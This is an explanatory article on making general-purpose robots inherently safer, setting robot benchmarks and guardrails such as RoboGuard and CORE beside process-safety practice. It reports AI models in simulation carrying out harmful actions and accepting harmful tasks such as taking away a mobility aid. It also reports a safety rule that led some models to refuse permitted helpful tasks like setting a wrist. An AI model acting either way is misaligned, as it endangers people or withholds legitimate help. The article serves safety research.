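# Inherently safer design for general-purpose robots

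## General-purpose robots and the hazards they carry

A general-purpose robot takes open-ended instructions and carries out many different physical tasks. Most working robots do neither. A welding arm in a car plant repeats one programmed path behind a fence, and a robot vacuum does a single job and has very little strength. When a general-purpose robot is told to "clear the table", its software has to work out everything the instruction leaves out, such as which objects to move, where to put them, and how hard to grip them.

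Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, use almost the same definition under the name "generalist robot". They define it as an AI system with a body that takes a task instruction and sensor readings (vision, touch, joint position) and changes the world in response. Neither definition mentions shape, so the robot doesn't need legs or a human outline, although most of the published numbers are about humanoids.

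### From an instruction to a movement

Someone might ask a general-purpose robot to find a cup, wash it and put it in a particular place. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how such robots work, follows a task like this through the whole machine.

A model trained on text and images first matches the word "cup" to a region of the camera image and picks the next step, such as reaching for the handle. A motion policy, a neural network trained largely on demonstrations, turns that step and the latest images into movements for the arm and gripper. Developers often merge the two into one network, called a vision-language-action model. A motor controller then works out the command for each joint, measures the joint's actual position, and corrects the difference. The planning can run more slowly than these corrections, which have to be fast. The cycle repeats as new sensor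 readings come in.

A general-purpose robot can fail even when no one gives it a bad instruction. A camera image shows a cup's shape but leaves its weight and slipperiness uncertain. People and objects keep moving while the software computes, so a target's position can be out of date before the arm arrives. Gao and colleagues describe a gripper that closes without securing the cup. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grasp unsuitable or the movement late. Knowing only that the gripper closed isn't enough to tell which of these happened, or even whether it is holding anything. This routine error is a nuisance with a cup but can scald someone when the robot is handling a pan of boiling water.

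Words enter this chain only at the top, and software that refuses a command because of its wording acts there. The force comes from the motors and moving parts at the bottom, and a 30 kg arm has the same mass whether the robot was told to stir the soup or to hit somebody.

### Where the robots are in late 2026

Market researchers track shipments of humanoid robots. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimated that more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, about four times as many as a year earlier. Over 16,000 more shipped in the third quarter, bringing the total for the first three quarters above 38,000, according to Counterpoint figures reported in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) and Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the research firm Omdia counted a little over 13,000 shipments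 in all of 2025. The Chinese makers AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 of those, and Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most.

Many shipped robots do not do chores or factory labour. Over 60% of the first-half shipments went to entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data. Service and guidance roles took about 19%, manufacturing 13% (roughly 2,900 robots) and logistics 5% (roughly 1,100). Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 and that the number actually working is in the low thousands. This is one executive's guess on an investment site, and its total doesn't match Omdia's, but it is consistent with Counterpoint's breakdown. The same analysis found that Agility Robotics, which listed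 on Nasdaq in November, has three robots at its flagship customer.

Warehouses and commercial kitchens come closest to real general-purpose use. The logistics company GXO plans to bring in up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). Robot.com's R-noid, a humanoid upper body on wheels, packs orders and loads boxes. *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* (Popa, 2026) describes it as a machine for kitchens and warehouses. About a dozen customers had nearly 40 R-noids in commercial use by June, according to 智东西's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026). One R-noid loads food into delivery robots at a golf course in New York.

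Home use is further behind. A San Francisco company has started a cleaning service with humanoids (Frandino, 2026, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*). *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (Euronews, 2026) puts the price of such a service at €26 an hour. Experts who spoke to CBS News expect wider adoption to take years (*Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, 2026). Weave Robotics sells Isaac 1, which folds laundry and tidies rooms, for $7,999. It has wheels instead of legs and no fingers (Popa, 2026, *Weave Robotics Isaac 1*), and people can also operate it remotely (Knutsson, 2026, *Would you pay $8,000 for a robot to fold laundry?*).

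1X takes pre-orders for NEO, a humanoid in a soft knitted suit, and has promised the first home deliveries for 2026. NEO weighs just under 30 kg but can reportedly lift 70 kg and carry 25 kg, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*, so a light robot can still be strong. The company's California factory can build 10,000 robots in its first year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*.

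All this limits what anyone can learn from the safety record so far. A robot that dances on a stage or picks up blocks in a laboratory spends few hours doing forceful work near untrained people, so even a clean record there would be weak evidence about safety in kitchens. But untrained people's exposure to robots is growing. Eastmoney's report attributes most of the third-quarter growth to parks, shops and other public places, where bystanders are untrained and may include children.

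### Harm, hazard and risk

Inherently safer design depends on distinguishing harm, hazard and risk. Harm is physical injury or damage to health. A hazard is a property of a thing or situation that can cause harm, such as moving mass, a blade or heat. Risk combines the severity of a possible harm with its probability. The definitions of harm and risk are standard in machinery safety, and Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) apply them to robots that work around people in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*.

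When a cook carries a pan of near-boiling water from the stove to the sink, the heat of the water is the hazard and a scald is the harm. The risk combines how likely a scald is with how bad it would be. A toddler who wanders in raises the risk sharply, although the hazard is the same. A lid makes a spill less likely but doesn't change the hazard. Halving the amount of water reduces the hazard, and probably the size of the burn. Letting the water cool to 40 °C first removes the scalding hazard, so the cook could trip without scalding anyone.

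Harm in this sense excludes some problems that also worry Sinha and colleagues, such as robots that film people in private, make offensive gestures or deceive their owners. These problems are real, but a lighter arm or a blunter tool would not prevent them.

### Five groups of hazards

Impact and crushing hazards come from the robot's own movement, as when an arm strikes someone or pins a hand against a worktop. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that even a compliant-looking robot can load the body harmfully through high speed, heavy moving parts, a narrow contact surface, energy stored in its springs, gravity, or a controller that pushes back too hard. The harm also depends on which part of the body is hit and whether it can recoil. A blow to the shoulder of someone free to move is likely to do less damage than the same blow to a head that is already against a wall.

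The tools and objects a robot holds add hazards that the robot alone doesn't have. An arm slow and light enough to bump into people safely is still dangerous with a knife in its gripper, so a limit on contact force is little help in assessing a blade. A dropped glass or a tilted pan can injure someone without the arm touching them. Pagliarani and colleagues restrict their mathematical treatment to blunt impact and sustained pressure, and say that clamping, sharp contact, heat, electricity and chemicals each need additional criteria.

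A robot can also fall, which makes its whole weight a hazard, along with whatever it was carrying. A two-legged robot has to keep balancing to stay upright, so switching it off in an emergency can make it fall. A robot with a wide, wheeled base stays upright when switched off, but it can still tip on a step or when someone pulls on its outstretched arm.

A robot can also cause injury through hazards already in the room, such as the stove, the gas supply, the stairs and the cleaning cupboard. The robot's strength hardly matters here. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of a blanket left on a space heater, peanuts served to someone with an allergy, and bleach mixed with ammonia by a robot whose owner only asked for a clean kitchen. Each movement is gentle and the injury comes later, sometimes long after the robot has moved on, so measuring speed or force would not have revealed the danger.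 Sinha and colleagues think that listing all such cases in advance is infeasible.

Unlike the other hazards, deliberate misuse is caused by a person's intention. Sinha and colleagues describe a range from users who test whether the robot will do something mildly unsafe to attackers who plan a specific injury. Every skill a developer adds gives these people more ways to misuse the robot. An attacker may not even need to instruct the robot. Many of the models are too large to run on the robot and run on remote servers instead, so someone who breaks into the connection could send movement commands directly or edit a warning sign out of the camera images.

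Misuse adds no new source of energy. An attacker would use the same knife that could cut a bystander by accident. A robot that cannot hold a knife cannot cause either injury with one, and no software has to judge anyone's motives, but the robot also loses useful functions such as chopping an onion.

### Can the danger come out by design?

The strength, reach and tool use that make a general-purpose robot useful also account for most of its danger. Pagliarani and colleagues describe this conflict between usefulness and safety. Many useful tasks require a robot to be close to people or touch them deliberately, and a robot that always avoids people may stop or back away so often that they can't work with it. But a robot that relies on sensing and prediction to touch people safely can fail when its view is blocked, its model of human movement is wrong or its feedback arrives late.

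Software can refuse commands or judge the scene before acting. Process engineers, who run plants that handle flammable and explosive chemicals, tend to ask first whether the hazard needs to be there at all. A general-purpose robot is built for strength, reach and tool use, so its designer must ask how much of the danger they can remove while keeping the robot able to do its work.

The answer will differ from task to task, so a specific example is useful. A hypothetical kitchen robot on wheels weighs 40 kg, reaches 0.8 m, has 6 kg of moving mass in each arm and carries 1 kg. Its owner wants six things from it.

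| Task | What the task needs | How it can injure |
|---|---|---|
| Loading a dishwasher | Reach into a low, cramped space; a firm hold on wet plates | The arm pins a hand against the rack; a plate breaks |
| Carrying a pan of hot water | Steady movement with a load that slops about | The water scalds someone |
| Chopping vegetables | A blade and downward force | The blade cuts a person |
| Opening a jar | A strong grip and a twist | The grip crushes a finger; the glass shatters |
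| Fetching medicine | Correct identification, almost no strength | The person takes the wrong drug |
| Helping a person stand | Deliberate contact and firm support | The person falls, or the robot tips onto them |

This robot is weak compared with those on sale. NEO weighs less and reportedly carries 25 times as much. A stronger comparison design has 30 kg of moving mass per arm and carries 5 kg. Two of its arms outweigh the entire weaker robot. Its payload and moving mass are both five times greater, and because kinetic energy is proportional to mass, each arm also has five times the energy at any given speed.

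The heavier robot's extra strength helps with cooking. A litre of water weighs 1 kg without the pan, so the lighter robot can manage only a small, partly filled pan, while the heavier one can carry a large pot of pasta water, which also means more scalding water to spill. For fetching medicine, the heavier arms add an impact hazard and no benefit. A knife is equally sharp in either robot's gripper. Neither robot can lift an adult, so when helping a person stand, each can at most provide a steady support. Other things being equal, the heavier robot does this better because it is harder to pull over.

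## What filtering instructions costs in capability

An instruction filter is software that blocks or refuses a command based on its content. Chatbots rely on similar filters, which can refuse a request for a bomb recipe on the wording alone because the request is dangerous whoever sends it. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* contrasts this with pouring boiling water from a kettle, where the tilt, the flow and the path of the arm are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

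The command can also be the same. "Pour the water" doesn't specify where anyone's hand is. If a filter checks only those words, it can either allow the command, and the robot will occasionally scald someone, or block it, and the robot can't make tea. The kitchen robot's owner has the same problem with all six tasks on their list, because none sounds dangerous as an instruction but each can injure someone.

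### Actions that are useful in one setting and harmful in another

Failure-First, a research project on how AI-controlled robots fail, has tried to put a number on this problem, which it calls competence-danger coupling. Its coefficient, gamma, describes one capability at a time, such as handling objects:

gamma = (actions that are useful in some setting and harmful in another) ÷ (all actions in the capability)

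When gamma is 0, the useful and harmful actions don't overlap, so a filter can block the harmful ones without reducing the robot's capability. When gamma is 1, every action the filter blocks is one the owner sometimes needs.

Suppose the kitchen robot has only ten actions.

| Action | Useful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Pour from the kettle | Into a mug | Onto a hand |
| Press the knife down | On an onion | On a finger |
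| Close the gripper hard | On a jar lid | On a finger |
| Carry the pan forward | Across a clear floor | Into a toddler |
| Push the dishwasher rack in | Into an empty machine | Against a hand |
| Swing the microwave door shut | With nothing in the way | Onto a cat |
| Hand over the pills | To a patient who needs a dose | To a patient who has just taken one |
| Pull a person up by the arm | When they want to stand | When the arm is broken |
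| Turn off the burner | After cooking | (none) |
| Look at the worktop | Before any task | (none) |

Eight of the ten instructions can be either safe or harmful, so gamma is 0.8. A filter that blocked all eight would leave the robot able only to turn off the burner and look at the worktop.

Failure-First publishes similarly high values of about 1.0 for object handling and about 0.9 for multi-step planning, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary text generation. These are one analyst's ordinal estimates, not counts of actions, so at most they rank the capabilities. The same analyst also produced the scores that the project uses to check them, which Failure-First acknowledges is circular.

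A bigger problem is that gamma depends on how finely someone describes the actions. Suppose the list also names the target. "Pour from the kettle" becomes "pour into a mug" and "pour onto a hand", and the knife, gripper, pan, rack and door actions split in the same way. The list now has 16 actions. Only handing over the pills and pulling someone up are still both useful and harmful, so gamma is 2/16, or about 0.13, even though the robot and the kitchen haven't changed. Including force and speed would separate other cases, such as a gentle and a crushing grip on someone's hand. It wouldn't help with handing over the pills, because whether that helps or harms depends on when the patient last took one.

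It is just as easy to raise gamma, because the definition requires only that a harmful setting exist, however rare. Pouring into a mug is harmful if the mug is cracked, and turning off the burner can leave the chicken half raw. With a little imagination, all ten actions count, so gamma is 1 and can't be used to distinguish a kettle from a light switch.

A gamma near 1 makes filtering more or less hopeless if the filter reads only the command. Failure-First goes further and defines coupling so that preventing the harmful use necessarily prevents the useful one, which is the point in dispute. It contrasts this with a speed limiter, which can stop a car from speeding past houses and still allow the same speed on a motorway. But driving at 110 km/h is also useful in one place and harmful in another. The limiter can separate the two cases because it uses the car's location, and a robot with a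 camera has the same kind of information.

Failure-First measures the usefulness lost per unit of harm a filter prevents, and this ratio depends heavily on the filter. As an invented example, suppose a robot makes 1,000 useful pours a year, each worth one unit, and would also scald someone once, a harm of 500 units. A filter that blocks all pouring has a ratio of 1,000/500, or 2. A filter that checks for hands under the spout, and wrongly blocks 50 pours, has a ratio of 50/500, or 0.1, even though gamma is the same in both cases.

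Failure-First leaves open the possibility of safe robots but argues that they need a model of the physical world, so that software can work out what an action would do in a particular room. Its top research priority is to give its automatic grader a description of the scene for 20 recorded cases and see whether the grader detects more of the danger. It reports no result from this test yet.

### What a safety rule did to useful force

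In *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, Xie, Rice and Correll (2025) measured how much capability a robot loses under a filter-like rule when it has to push on a human body. They used three vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text. Each model received a picture of the scene and had to return the push and twist the robot should apply. The helpful tasks were setting a dislocated wrist, making a first surgical cut and massaging a neck. The harmful ones were breaking a wrist, stabbing a man and strangling someone.

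Half the queries included Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. These queries also told the model to stop if its answer might break that law. Three models each received five versions of the prompt, with and without this rule, for six tasks. Ten repeats of each combination made 1,800 queries. Another 360 queries asked for grip forces in four helpful tasks, such as checking a swollen wrist for a fracture, and two harmful ones.

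With the rule, harmful force plans fell from 53% to 19% of queries, and helpful ones fell from 50% to about 38%. For grips, harmful plans fell from 67% to 1.7%, but helpful ones also fell by half, from 91% to 45%.

Setting a dislocated wrist might well injure someone, so a model that follows the rule's wording literally should refuse. Xie and colleagues chose a simple rule to preserve the models' physical reasoning, and left more careful rules to later work.

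The rule's effect varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With the rule, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered none of the helpful grip requests, down from 73% without it. GPT-4.1 Mini answered all 40 of its helpful requests with or without the rule. Only one of the 60 harmful grip requests got through across all three models, so GPT-4.1 Mini refused at least 19 of its 20. Both models had the same rule and the same tasks, so the lost help must come from how each model applied the rule and can't be a fixed consequence of safety. Results were more mixed for force planning, where GPT-4.1 Mini's rate of helpful plans fell only from 75% to 72%, but it still produced harmful plans in 27% of queries.

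These percentages measure willingness more than skill. A plan counted as harmful or helpful if its force exceeded a fixed cut-off or its grip force was above zero. No robot carried out the plans, and the scoring did not check whether a plan would set a wrist correctly. Some of the drop in helpfulness reflected weaker pushes. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average force on helpful tasks fell from 5.1 to 3.6, below the cut-off of 5, but a massage with less force isn't obviously less helpful.

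Asking a model to think about safety before it acts can similarly reduce its capability. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 161 simulated household tasks containing 388 risks. In one task, the robot has to wipe a stained plate before putting food on it. Some prompts gave only a general reminder about hazards, while others told the model to list the risks first and then plan around them. Listing the risks raised the share of safety conditions that the models met by 9.3% on average, but lowered task completion by 9.4%.

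The trade is less even than it looks, because a completed task isn't necessarily a safely completed one. With the general reminder, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of its tasks, but only 33.8% safely. When it listed the risks first, it completed 53.8%, and the safe share was still 33.8%. The net drop was therefore entirely in unsafe completions, which hardly count as lost capability. Safe completions rose from 42.5% to 52.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and fell from 38.8% to 33.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

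Lu and colleagues also tried naming the exact safety conditions in the prompt. GPT-4o then completed 76.3% of its tasks, 67.5% of them safely, which is twice its earlier safe rate. It could mostly work around hazards that the prompt named, but a robot in a real kitchen won't be given a list of them.

### Safety and usefulness in 2026 models

A filter should at least catch commands that are openly harmful. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) asked four chatbots from December 2023 whether each of 31 harmful tasks was acceptable for a robot to do. HuggingChat (running Meta's Llama 2) accepted ten, ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) eight, Google's Gemini three and Microsoft's Copilot one.

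All four models accepted taking away a disabled person's mobility aid without permission. People who rely on wheelchairs or canes compare this to breaking their leg, according to Lindahl's (2025) summary of the research for Carnegie Mellon University. Several models also rated brandishing a kitchen knife at office workers as acceptable or feasible.

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues call a system unsafe if it fails on a single prompt, and they count refusing a harmless task as safe. That standard is sensible for certification, but it can't measure how much capability refusals take away, because a robot that refused everything would pass.

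*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured harm and usefulness together on twelve current models. Each model controlled a simulated arm at a kitchen table by choosing from a short list of movements, and it could also refuse. In 91 hazardous scenes, carrying out the instruction always leads to harm, so refusing is the right answer. In one of these, the robot has to close a microwave door with a cat in its path. Another 12 scenes involved the same kinds of action with nothing at risk. The table shows eight of the twelve models.

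| Model | Refused because of the danger | Caused harm | Completed harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 72.2% | 23.8% | 91.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 72.2% | 26.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.3% | 31.1% | 83.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.8% | 39.2% | 86.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 24.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.8% | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.4% | 69.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 3.3% | 2.9% | 8.3% |

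Refusing dangerous tasks does not always make a model less useful. Gemini 4 Argon ties for the most refusals and also completes the most harmless tasks. Qwen3-VL-235B causes almost no harm, but only because it can complete hardly any tasks.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares different models instead of one model with and without a rule. Each model also had only 36 harmless runs, and a failed run could be a wrongful refusal or a failed attempt to grasp an object. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that a robot can become safer only by becoming less useful.

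The experiment also supports the point about wording. The twelve models caused harm in 49.7% of runs when only the image showed the hazard. When the words alone revealed it, as in an instruction to put a knife on a baby, the models still caused harm in 25.2% of runs. The figure for the two models that refused most often, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2, was 9.9%.

Most models could recognise danger when asked. In tests by Chang and colleagues, ten of the twelve identified more than 87% of the hazardous instructions as risky. GPT-6 Luna identified 95.6%, but caused harm in 63.4% of runs when it controlled the arm. In about half of all harmful runs, the model's written notes never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Reminding the models that the people and animals were living beings raised refusals from 27.3% to 36.6% and cut harm from 37.4% to 30.4%. Chang and colleagues tested the reminder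 only in hazardous scenes, so whether it impairs performance in harmless ones is unknown.

The models did worst in poisoning scenes, such as leaving a closed medicine bottle within a baby's reach, and caused harm in 61.1% of them. GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 94.7% of poisoning scenes, but in none of the scenes where following the instruction would burn or scald a person or a pet.

Chang and colleagues also tested vision-language-action models, which can't refuse in words. They trained one, π0.5, on harmless demonstrations of similar tasks. Its completion of harmless tasks doubled, from 19.4% to 38.9%, and its harm rate rose from 19.0% to 34.6%. Better skills made the robot both more useful and more dangerous because it had no mechanism for stopping it when a task was harmful. Failure-First describes this coupling.

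All of this took place in simulation, where "harm" means that objects reached a dangerous arrangement. The scenes also don't allow the robot to move the cat and then close the door, which is the best response in many real kitchens.

### Guardrails that take the scene into account

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond alignment* that AI-controlled robots need layered, context-aware guardrails. A context-aware guardrail is software that uses the scene, as well as the wording of an instruction, to decide whether to allow an action. It could let a robot pour from a kettle into a mug but stop it from pouring over someone's hand.

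*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a 2026 position paper, lists three things such software has to check: whether an action stays within physical limits, makes sense in the situation, and fits what people intend and expect. The proposed design has one layer that monitors the robot and another that intervenes. It also coordinates how cautious the layers are, because the robot may end up doing very little if every layer adds its own safety margin.

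People can deliberately trick AI-controlled robots into unsafe actions. In tests of such attacks, Ravichandran, Robey and Kumar (2025) found that their guardrail, RoboGuard, cut the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5% without making safe plans any worse. RoboGuard uses a separate language model to work out what general safety rules mean in the robot's current surroundings.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a guardrail for mobile robots that needs only a general instruction to behave safely, not rules for specific places. A vision-language model looks at the camera image and writes short rules, for example that the space between two traffic cones is unsafe. Other software finds the cones in the image and marks the space on a floor map made of 0.2 m squares. A square counts as safe if at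 least half of the sightings that fall in it are safe.

The controller then changes the robot's movement as little as possible while keeping it out of the unsafe area. If h is the distance to the edge of that area, the controller enforces

dh/dt ≥ −0.25h

with h in metres and time in seconds. Two metres from the edge, the robot can approach at up to 0.5 m/s. At 0.4 m it can approach at only 0.1 m/s, and at the edge it has to stop. A movement that already satisfies the limit goes ahead unchanged, which is why the guardrail costs so little capability.

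Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues ran 60 simulated trials in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. In half of them the robot's planned route was safe, and in the other half it led somewhere the robot shouldn't go. They compared CORE with ordinary obstacle avoidance and with a version of CORE whose rules a language model had written in advance, without seeing the scene.

| Guardrail | Safe trials allowed | Unsafe trials stopped |
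|---|---|---|
| CORE | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Rules written in advance | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Looking at the scene raised the number of unsafe trials stopped from 5 to 28 without causing the robot to lose any safe ones. This is the most direct evidence against the pessimistic reading of gamma.

Written reasoning improved CORE's predictions about both safe and unsafe areas. On a set of 100 images, its model was correct about safe areas 91% of the time and about unsafe areas 85% of the time, compared with 61% and 77% without written reasoning. So the trade-off in IS-Bench doesn't always hold, although written reasoning increased the time per image from 2.8 to 4.1 seconds.

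The delay matters more for an arm than for a walking robot. At a modest 0.5 m/s, the kitchen robot's gripper would cover its whole 0.8 m reach in 1.6 seconds. A child could put a hand under the kettle, and the water could land on it, before the guardrail had finished processing the previous image. A smaller model took 2.2 seconds, but it was right about unsafe areas only 67% of the time. Faster hardware should reduce the delay, but CORE controls where a robot goes, so its results provide little evidence about whether the same method would work for pouring or cutting.

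CORE also did somewhat worse outside simulation. On a real four-legged robot in a laboratory, it allowed 13 of 15 safe runs and stopped 13 of 15 unsafe ones. Most of the errors came from missing an object or putting the danger in the wrong place on the map. If a guardrail in the kitchen performed equally well, and the robot met one dangerous situation a week, it would fail to stop about seven a year.

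A guardrail makes those seven events rarer but not milder. The water is still near boiling and the arm still has its full mass, so a guardrail makes more sense as the last layer of protection than as the only one. A list of permitted tasks or a physical limit on force would still work when the guardrail has misread the scene.

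## How process engineers remove hazards by design

In 1974 a chemical plant at Flixborough in England leaked cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, and the vapour cloud exploded. Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, blame a badly engineered bypass pipe. They add that the same pipe failure would have done much less harm if the plant had held less cyclohexane, if the liquid had been below its boiling point, or if the control room had been further away.

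The plant held so much cyclohexane because little of it reacted on each pass and the rest was recirculated. Trevor Kletz, in *Inherently Safer Plants*, described the unreacted material as getting "free rides". The cyclohexane was also hot and under pressure, so any leak turned straight into vapour and spray.

Kletz, who worked for the chemical company ICI, gave a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak" in Widnes on 14 December 1977, according to *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* (2023), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. Engineers usually accepted a hazard and then added equipment to control it. Kletz asked whether a plant needed so much dangerous material, whether a safer material would do, and whether the process had to run so hot or at such high pressure.

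Engineers call a design inherently safer when it removes or shrinks a hazard instead of adding protection against it. "Safer" is a comparison, and it applies to one hazard at a time. A kitchen robot with light arms is inherently safer than one with heavy arms if it bumps into someone, but it's no safer if it spills boiling water on them.

### Four ways to shrink a hazard

The institute's Center for Chemical Process Safety groups the methods into four strategies: minimize, substitute, moderate and simplify.

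Minimizing means having less of the dangerous material or energy. A long, thin tube can sometimes replace a large reaction vessel. Kletz cites a 1983 estimate by Middleton and Revill that 20,000 tonnes a year could in theory pass through a pipe 5 cm wide, which for a liquid as dense as water requires a flow of only about 0.3 m/s. If the tube breaks, its width limits the rate of the leak, and closing a valve stops it. Kletz also pointed to the toxic leak at Bhopal in India, ten years after Flixborough. Storing the chemical that escaped, methyl isocyanate, was convenient but not essential, and many companies drastically cut their stocks of it afterwards.

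The kitchen robot's owner could minimize the hot water the robot carries by cooking pasta in a wire basket. The robot lifts out the basket and leaves the pan on the stove, so the only scalding water it carries is what clings to the pasta. Someone could still knock the pan over.

Substitution replaces a dangerous material with a safer one. A public swimming pool can use a solid disinfectant instead of cylinders of chlorine gas. The replacement sometimes works less well. Some plants purify helium by passing it over very cold carbon, which can explode if the helium contains too much oxygen. Silica gel can replace the carbon and can't burn, but it is less efficient. A robot that loads the dishwasher could handle steel plates instead of china ones, so a dropped plate would leave no shards, but the owner couldn't use the plates in the microwave.

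When engineers moderate a hazard, they keep the material but use it in a milder form or under milder conditions. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, describes a plant that replaced pure ammonia with a 28% solution in water. This cut the distance that a dangerous cloud could drift after a leak by a factor of up to ten. For a robot, the simplest counterpart is a slower arm. Halving the arm's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, but the movement takes twice as long.

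Simplification removes opportunities for mistakes. At one plant, key relief valves, which release excess pressure, had been reinstalled backwards after maintenance because both ends had the same flange. The plant changed the flanges so that the valves fitted only one way. Similarly, a robot that fetches medicine could collect it from a dispenser that releases one dose at a time, so that it never has to choose between bottles. The drug would still be as potent as before, however. Because simplification leaves the hazard itself in place, Sandia National Laboratories (2012) does not count it as "first-order" inherent safety in its slides for a chemical safety course.

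### The order of controls

Few designs remove every hazard, so engineers need an order of preference for the protection they add. Process engineers divide measures into inherent, passive, active and procedural, which Hendershot illustrates with a lawn mower. A string trimmer is an inherent measure because it cuts grass without a spinning blade. The metal deck over a mower's blade is passive because it protects feet just by being there. A switch that disengages the blade when the user lets go of the handle is active because it has to detect something and respond. Training the user to wear steel-toed shoes is procedural and works only if the user remembers to wear them.

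Occupational safety specialists use five steps: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. Machine designers use the three steps of ISO 12100, the general international standard for reducing risk from machinery. They first make the design itself as safe as they can, then add safeguards, and finally tell users about the risks that remain.

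| Process safety | Occupational safety | ISO 12100 | Kitchen robot with hot water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Elimination, substitution | Inherently safe design | Leave the water on the stove |
| Passive | Engineering controls | Safeguarding | Carry the pan with a clamped lid |
| Active | Engineering controls | Safeguarding | Stop the arm when a sensor detects a person |
| Procedural | Administrative controls, protective equipment | Information for use | Tell the family to stay out of the kitchen |

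The match is only approximate. A process engineer would clearly call carrying half as much water an inherent measure, but it is neither elimination nor substitution in the ordinary sense, so it has no obvious place in the five-step list. Engineers also disagree about the boundary between inherent and passive. AIChE's 2023 article lists blast walls under moderation, while Kletz would call them passive. He pointed out that fireproof insulation can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. Using a material that doesn't burn avoids both problems.

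The upper steps are usually more reliable because fewer things have to go right. Suppose a robot has a sensor that detects hands, software that decides to stop, and a brake. If each works 99% of the time and they fail independently, all three work in about 97% of emergencies (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99). The clamped lid needs no sensor or brake, although someone has to fit it. If the robot doesn't carry hot water, no protection against scalds is needed.

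Instruction filters and context-aware guardrails are active measures under this classification. They have to detect a danger and respond to it every time, and the guardrail CORE sometimes failed to do this on a real robot. A software speed limit is also weaker than a motor geared to turn slowly, because someone can change the software without touching the machine.

Inherent measures, such as making a robot unable to hold a knife, also work against deliberate misuse. Sandia National Laboratories extends Kletz's slogan to security, arguing that nobody can steal, ignite or deliberately release a material that a plant doesn't have.

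Hendershot says the order of reliability holds "usually (but not always)", and real systems need several kinds of protection at once. In 2008 a vessel burst at an insecticide plant in West Virginia, killing two people. A tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical released at Bhopal, stood nearby. Murphy and Ackroyd credit a debris shield and water cannons with preventing a much worse disaster. The shield was a passive measure and the water cannons were active, though Murphy and Ackroyd present the outcome as a success for inherent safety. The inherent measure would have been to keep no methyl isocyanate there.

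### Dow's phosgene plant in Portugal

A redesign can greatly reduce a hazard even when a plant has to keep using the dangerous chemical, as a case from Portugal shows. The American company Dow Chemical bought a business that made ingredients for polyurethane, the plastic in many foams. The business's Portuguese plant made and used large amounts of phosgene, a highly toxic gas that Dow had little experience with. The slides from Sandia National Laboratories describe the case, based on an account by Richard Gowland of Dow.

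Dow first scored the plant on an index of how badly a toxic release could affect people nearby. The score was 60% higher than for any of Dow's other European operations. A significant part of the risk came from a pipeline that held 7,500 kg of liquid chlorine, one of the two ingredients of phosgene, at eight times atmospheric pressure.

The engineers converted the pipeline to carry chlorine as a gas. Gas is much less dense than liquid, so this cut the amount of chlorine in the pipe by 90%, to about 750 kg. They also built the new pipeline inside an outer casing (a passive measure) with leak detectors (an active one), which now had to protect against a much smaller potential leak.

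The plant heated and cooled its chemicals with steam and water. Poor drying of the pipes led to corrosion, which eventually let water into the process, so Dow put other fluids between the water and the process chemicals. With corrosion under control, it could also install pumps and valves with better seals. Some of the plant's cleaning equipment became unnecessary when a supplier agreed to provide purer carbon monoxide, the other ingredient of phosgene.

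The largest single stock of hazardous material fell from 50 tonnes to one. Leaks became smaller and much rarer, and Dow estimated that the risk to the public had fallen by several orders of magnitude. The investment returned 46%, partly because yields improved and maintenance costs fell.

This is a company's account of its own success. The 46% covers the whole package, so it doesn't show that converting the chlorine pipeline alone would have paid for itself. One of the new cooling fluids, Freon 114, was a chlorofluorocarbon, a type of chemical that industry has since had to phase out because it damages the environment. But the case shows that a plant can cut its largest stock by 98% while keeping its product and most of its chemistry.

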